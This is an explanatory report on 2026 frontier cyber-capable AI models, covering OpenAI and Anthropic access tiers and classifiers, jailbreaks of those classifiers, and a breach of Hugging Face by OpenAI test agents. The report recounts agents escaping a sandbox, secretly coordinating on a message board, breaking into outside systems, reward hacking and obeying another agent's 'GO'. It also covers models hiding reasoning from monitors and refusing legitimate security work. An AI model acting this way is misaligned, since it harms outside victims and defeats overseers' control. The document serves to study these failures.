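| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
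| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI based its September designation of Astra on benchmarks and on tests led by security experts. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a complete attack. The score may partly reflect what Astra learned about these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

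During that second test, Astra also found two zero-day flaws and used them in its attack. This is stronger evidence than the perfect score, since Astra could not have learned the flaws from a published report. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

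OpenAI ran the benchmarks and made the designation itself. It said it was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, whose confirmation would provide an outside check. Google had earlier confirmed a serious V8 flaw found by GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it fixed and entered in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-15903.

In outside tests of Astra, AISI's Zero Energy result supports the designation, while Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets counts against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's own evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, longer runs or further training could reveal more ability. That caution favours the higher rating.

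The published benchmark results for Astra came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product, but Blue customers could not yet use Astra with relaxed safeguards at release. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the standard release refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got broader access first.

### The safeguards OpenAI added before release

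For Astra, OpenAI put more of its effort into the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is substantial for a model with Critical ability, but an attacker's actual success rate may differ. The tests, reported in the system card, ran without the classifiers that protect the released product. They also used prompts written to defeat earlier models, which could make Astra's improvement look larger. OpenAI tried to correct for Astra's familiarity with such prompts by taking half of them from an attacker model it had not used in training.

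Astra now refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and monitoring of those accounts covers more than a single conversation. The wider monitoring could catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did, but only if OpenAI has already flagged the account.

Other safeguards address what Astra might do without a malicious user. OpenAI built a test in which an agent faced very hard or impossible hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both models ran without active production safeguards. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had denied it permission to act.

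On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI expanded the system card to say that zero attempts in a test do not establish that a model will behave the same way elsewhere. It added that evaluation awareness limits what the tests can show, since a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in real work. OpenAI also used a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, which are closer to ordinary use. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol.

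OpenAI added automated monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, modelled on the system it uses internally. Classifiers read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops without that option.

This layer became less dependable just as OpenAI extended it to customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI had not seen Astra hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules. But the monitor matters most when Astra does break them, and Astra's reasoning may reveal less in those cases.

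### Refusals of legitimate work

Security teams complained about refusals throughout the programme. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some partners had found that earlier models refused to answer dual-use questions. In August, after two further cyber models, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across several companies' models. OpenAI's own figure supports these complaints, as GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model made for vetted specialists, had failed to complete more than two in five advanced requests.

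OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. The announcement gave no estimate of how often these interruptions would happen. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the restrictions in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, arguing that without adequate safeguards, Astra's cyber abilities could make attackers more effective.

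OpenAI had promised Blue customers advanced use of Astra after the first testers. By late November, it had given that access only to Blue users whose organisations also had Red approval. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) illustrates what the other Blue users lacked with one of OpenAI's tests of remote attacks, in which Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, while the new GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

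### GPT-6 Cyber and the independent researcher

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Red customers. It is a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI rated it Critical, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI says the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and developed working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws. IBTimes Australia cautions that independent verification is limited so far.

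Red approval now gives customers a more capable model for most cyber tasks, as well as permission to do more. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most of these tasks even when Astra does not refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop).

The tighter rules most obviously hurt independent researchers. In August, OpenAI described Red as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November it accepted applications only from businesses, though a few individuals kept access as exceptions. In April, Matin had told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also written that it did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The later rules are hard to reconcile with either statement, although OpenAI has a much better reason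 to be selective with a model it rates Critical than it had with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

To address unequal access, OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. It also plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers, but neither measure helps researchers who work alone.

### What an identity check cannot establish

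An identity check can confirm who holds an account, but the holder may still lie about which systems they have permission to attack. OpenAI's terms forbid unauthorised testing and the resale of access, and its monitoring may detect violations. A dishonest employee of an approved security firm would still start with fewer obstacles than an anonymous attacker.

The checks can also fail technically. By mid-November OpenAI had found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. On its support page, it apologised for what it called its own error and asked those users to apply again, but it did not describe the fault or guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI required new verification, so some accounts may have passed a faulty check. Anyone who fails verification has little recourse, because support staff cannot override the decision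 or explain the checks behind it.

Physical security keys protect accounts when people sign in, but programs authenticate with API keys, which attackers can steal, as they did from Anthropic's customers. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen key much less useful elsewhere. Customers of the earlier models have less protection of this kind.

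OpenAI also cannot see everything its customers do. In April it warned that it might limit the use of permissive models where it kept no record of requests or where customers reached the models through another company's platform. By late November it was offering Blue and Red through Amazon's Bedrock service. GPT-6 Cyber customers whose data OpenAI does not retain must set up an additional safety-processing system before using the model.

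Agents can also overstep while working for honest customers, and the measured progress on this separate problem is encouraging. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside the authorised scope in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI again ran these tests itself, and an agent that runs thousands of times could still overstep even at the lower rate.

Some researchers object that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised by The Vanguard USA. If Haigh is right that such models will catch up with Astra during 2027, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra will by then mostly slow down the people who apply for access.

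## Anthropic's cyber classifiers: Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, whereas OpenAI trained separate cyber models for its vetted customers. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block most offensive security work, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with those blocks lifted. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both after a US government order. Anthropic attributed the order to a jailbreak that it considered minor.

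### Project Glasswing and the first blocks

The split began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

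Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

Repairs have since lagged well behind discoveries. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in the year to 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of which may be false alarms, and had patched 629 flaws.

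Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a weaker model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview. It did so about a week later with Claude Opus 4.7, which came with automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber ability relative to its other skills. Jailbreaks can't unlock an ability the model lacks, but this approach also makes the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic did not keep later Opus models weak at cyber tasks, and by October it was describing Opus 5.5 as its "most capable cyber model yet".

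Anthropic's early blocks, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, applied to all users for requests that almost always serve an attacker, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic also blocked dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but professionals could apply through its Cyber Verification Program to have that block lifted.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed them yet. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier,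 Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

Anthropic reported that when nobody tried to evade its classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives an early example from ChatGPT called "Do Anything Now", a text that users could add to almost any forbidden request to get an answer. Anthropic also says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, but the test results are better evidence of how well the classifiers work.

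AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful cyber requests, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. That test used single requests, so it provides little evidence of whether the model would resist an operator who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did.

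The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag something, Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice. Someone whose harmless question about network settings is flagged therefore still gets a competent answer, but a penetration tester who wants an exploit may get nothing, because Opus 4.8 has its own blocks.

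Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. This lets investigators look for attacks spread over many requests. The company says it will not train models on this data, will log every time an employee views it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

### The four categories of cyber request

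In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the Fable 5 classifiers should and should not block. It sorts cyber requests into four categories, mainly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a penetration test | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
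| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems to see which services they run | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly test whether an intruder could evade their detection software, but Anthropic blocks help with this because real attackers evade detection so often.

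Anthropic lets Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, arguing that these searches help defenders more than attackers. It tries to block searches for complex flaws that usually only top experts would spot. The boundary between the two is hard to enforce in advance, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. It will also move whenever another developer releases a stronger model.

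The classifiers do not always match the list, which describes what Anthropic intends. In July, Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering under benign use. In October, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for verified access.

### How the safety margin works

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and Anthropic sets the threshold above which requests are blocked. It deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

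To use invented numbers, suppose users send 10,000 security-related requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It blocks requests that score 60 or more if the margin is narrow, and 30 or more if it is wide.

| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 85 | 97 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 198 | 990 |
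| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 30% | 9% |

The wider margin stops 12 more harmful requests and blocks 792 more legitimate ones, or 66 for each extra harmful request stopped. That may be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could help someone shut down a hospital, but it isn't if any other model would give the same answer. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the disruption to legitimate users when that model can do the job.

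The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request in the margin past the classifier, but the user then obtains only something that Anthropic considered low-risk. An attacker would need a stronger technique to reach the most dangerous abilities.

### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. The figure covers all users and all the classifiers, including those for biology and chemistry, so it doesn't show how often security professionals trigger them.

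In a second invented example, security professionals account for 20 of 1,000 sessions. The classifiers interrupt 15 of those 20 sessions and 30 of the other 980. They therefore interrupt 4.5% of all sessions, but 75% of the professionals' sessions.

Professionals had begun to complain about the Opus 4.7 blocks in April. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes running into them that month while using Claude Code for research. It argues that AI agents greatly speed up red teaming, in which specialists simulate an attack to test an organisation's defences. Anthropic lists red teaming and penetration testing as high-risk dual use for Fable 5, so it intends to block this work.

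Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found the safeguards too broad. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a review of the later Claude Opus 5, reports that users also had complaints about Fable 5 beyond security, including frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions and a 30-day retention policy that the review calls "onerous". It credits Opus 5 with addressing many of these concerns.

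### The suspension

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive issued under export control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

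The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to determine users' nationality.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it described as minor and already known.

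Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), she called the behaviour the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security and argued that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She said Anthropic was not paying her.

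Still, Anthropic intends the classifiers to block exploit development, and they had failed to do so. Amazon's finding did not show that anyone could reach Mythos-level abilities through Fable 5, but AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak meant that nobody could rule this out.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models whenever one is found would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

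### What changed before the redeployment

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the under-5% figure from launch may be too low for the redeployed product. Anthropic did not update the figure when it announced the change.

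On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its own list of partners, agreed with the government. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after ordering them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19 days between the order and its removal.

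According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre did think this of the old safeguards, that weakens the case for having suspended the model.

Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication and provide computing power for government tests. These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every leading developer.

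### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no common way to measure severity. Anthropic therefore published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

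An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
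| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak receives CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a database attack that anyone could copy from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

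Anthropic's other examples concern Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of them, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so Anthropic rates the jailbreak as more severe. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, but assessors could still raise the final level because the flaw itself is dangerous. In the remaining example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Every scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

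By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale, since weaker models could do everything in the report. A government that used the scale would have had little reason to suspend Fable 5. That suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale during the dispute. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is still sensible, though, because withdrawing one model offers little protection if attackers can get the same help from another.

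Because the baseline moves, if a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 falls to zero. The jailbreak's rating then drops even though attacks have become easier overall. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government can't use it to measure the total danger from AI models.

Security teams have long rated ordinary software flaws, mostly with a system called CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws on two decades of that experience to assess Anthropic's draft proposal, and considers the company's announcement one of the year's more consequential posts on AI safety. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft, opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the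 clock.

### Mythos inside other products

On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to more defenders without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. In Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, Mythos 5 examines the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask it to write an exploit, and a person must approve each patch.

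This arrangement suits tasks with a predictable result, such as a patch or a security alert. It is less useful to a penetration tester, who has to decide what to try next after seeing how a system responds.

### The three access tiers of October 2026

On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program for work that requires direct access. The program had previously offered one level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier. Like OpenAI, Anthropic checks applicants' identities, but it also sets conditions in each tier for how customers protect their access.

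| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
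| Main security conditions | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for the Specialized Access tier. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for that tier, because Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only defensive help.

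The evidence required for Red Team Access would make it harder for attackers to pretend to work for security firms, as GTG-1002 did. A testing firm must offer proof such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a record of recent work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

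The seven-day limit on API keys would reduce how long thieves could use stolen keys like those in Anthropic's threat reports. From 15 December, Defense Access customers must also adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with a system that lets a customer's programs prove their identity each time they connect.

Independent researchers have somewhat more access than under OpenAI's rules. They can use Mythos models through Defense Access, but they cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of the country they operate in or the customers they serve. It is more cautious with organisations that work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies, because of the risk that they will pass the capability on.

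By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control.

On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, Anthropic currently admits only exempt organisations to the programme, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme normally requires. These customers get reduced safeguards without the 30-day record that Anthropic introduced to detect attacks spread over many requests.

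## The Hugging Face breach: agents tested with safeguards switched off

OpenAI and Anthropic use access tiers and classifiers to restrict what customers can do, but in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of agents it was running itself. It was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with most of its production safeguards off, when the agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack another company, which makes this a control incident. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem three times in the previous seven weeks.

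### Why developers test with safeguards off

Developers test models with reduced safeguards to measure what the models can do without them, and use the results to help decide which safeguards each model needs. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the breach that it runs such tests without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximum ability.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, the agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, the agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, again to find the upper limit of their ability.

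Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the tests.

### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and reduced the models' refusals. The agents also ran without the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding agent to stay within bounds. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them, was off too. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

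OpenAI said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing cyber ability. That is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the exercises, but not to go without monitoring, since a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not change the score.

Containment therefore depended on the sandbox and the network controls around it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. Agents that should have been working separately shared this service, so it also connected them to one another. The service was a third-party program that OpenAI relied on to contain agents assigned to exploit software flaws, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws in it.

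### Three warnings before the breach

The agents began communicating without authorisation during training. On 12 May one of them left a note in the shared service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from environments that should have blocked access.

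An internal team noticed both problems in late May. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did with the information. It has acknowledged that the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know about the message board.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, but OpenAI does not give their reasons. A hacking test produces traffic that looks like an attack even when nothing is wrong, which may have made this activity easier to dismiss. However, the agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before.

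Agents then used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. This time OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the login that the agents shared, and blocked the route they had used to gain control. On 6 July it reported the flaw to the service's maker. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect.

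OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after repairing a compromised server. It had not recognised that its agents were organising among themselves and would probably try again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response were unaware of the message board and its significance. The responders of 27 June had already identified the board, and the team in May had seen it before them, but this information did not reach the people who restarted the tests.

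Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and it wrote in the summary published the same day that they "should have". It also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

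### From the restart to disclosure

The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and kept expanding their access until 13 July, without OpenAI noticing.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents, which had turned back to OpenAI's own network, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

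The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also said its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, which was a clue to the source of the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it was still finding and stopping a leftover version from the same family.

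### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the attacker had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

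Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked this work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its network. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have their own model ready before an incident. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

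The agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Despite this access, Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI found that its agents had also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

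Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

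### What OpenAI found when it tested the missing safeguards

After the breach OpenAI tried out its production safeguards on the same kind of work, or on records of what the agents had done.

| Safeguard missing from the test | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | They would have flagged the models' work on high-risk ExploitGym exercises as unsafe |
| Production harness and system prompt | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
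| Auto-review | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The system in use by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI ran these tests itself, knowing what had gone wrong, and calls the harness and auto-review experiments preliminary. It says in one place that it used ChatGPT's harness and in another that it used Codex's. Even if the true reduction were several times smaller than 100-fold, it would still be large. But OpenAI does not report how many exercises the agents still solved under the production harness, so it's hard to tell whether a developer could use it in such a test without distorting the results.

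The monitoring result is the most relevant to the breach, because monitoring does not defeat the purpose of the test. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors for the investigation, and it does not say how much this helped the system in this comparison. Staff would also have had to act on an alert. On 27 June they received one and correctly traced it to the agents, but the run continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

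OpenAI's explanation for this behaviour is that very persistent agents turned to forbidden methods when permitted ones failed. Two findings fit this explanation. The test's 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. However, an agent that solves its exercise quickly has little reason to ask for help, so some of this pattern would appear in any group that could communicate.

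The habits began in training. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. So did serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

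A few agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical in their reasoning, and left. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an outside company. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

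### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

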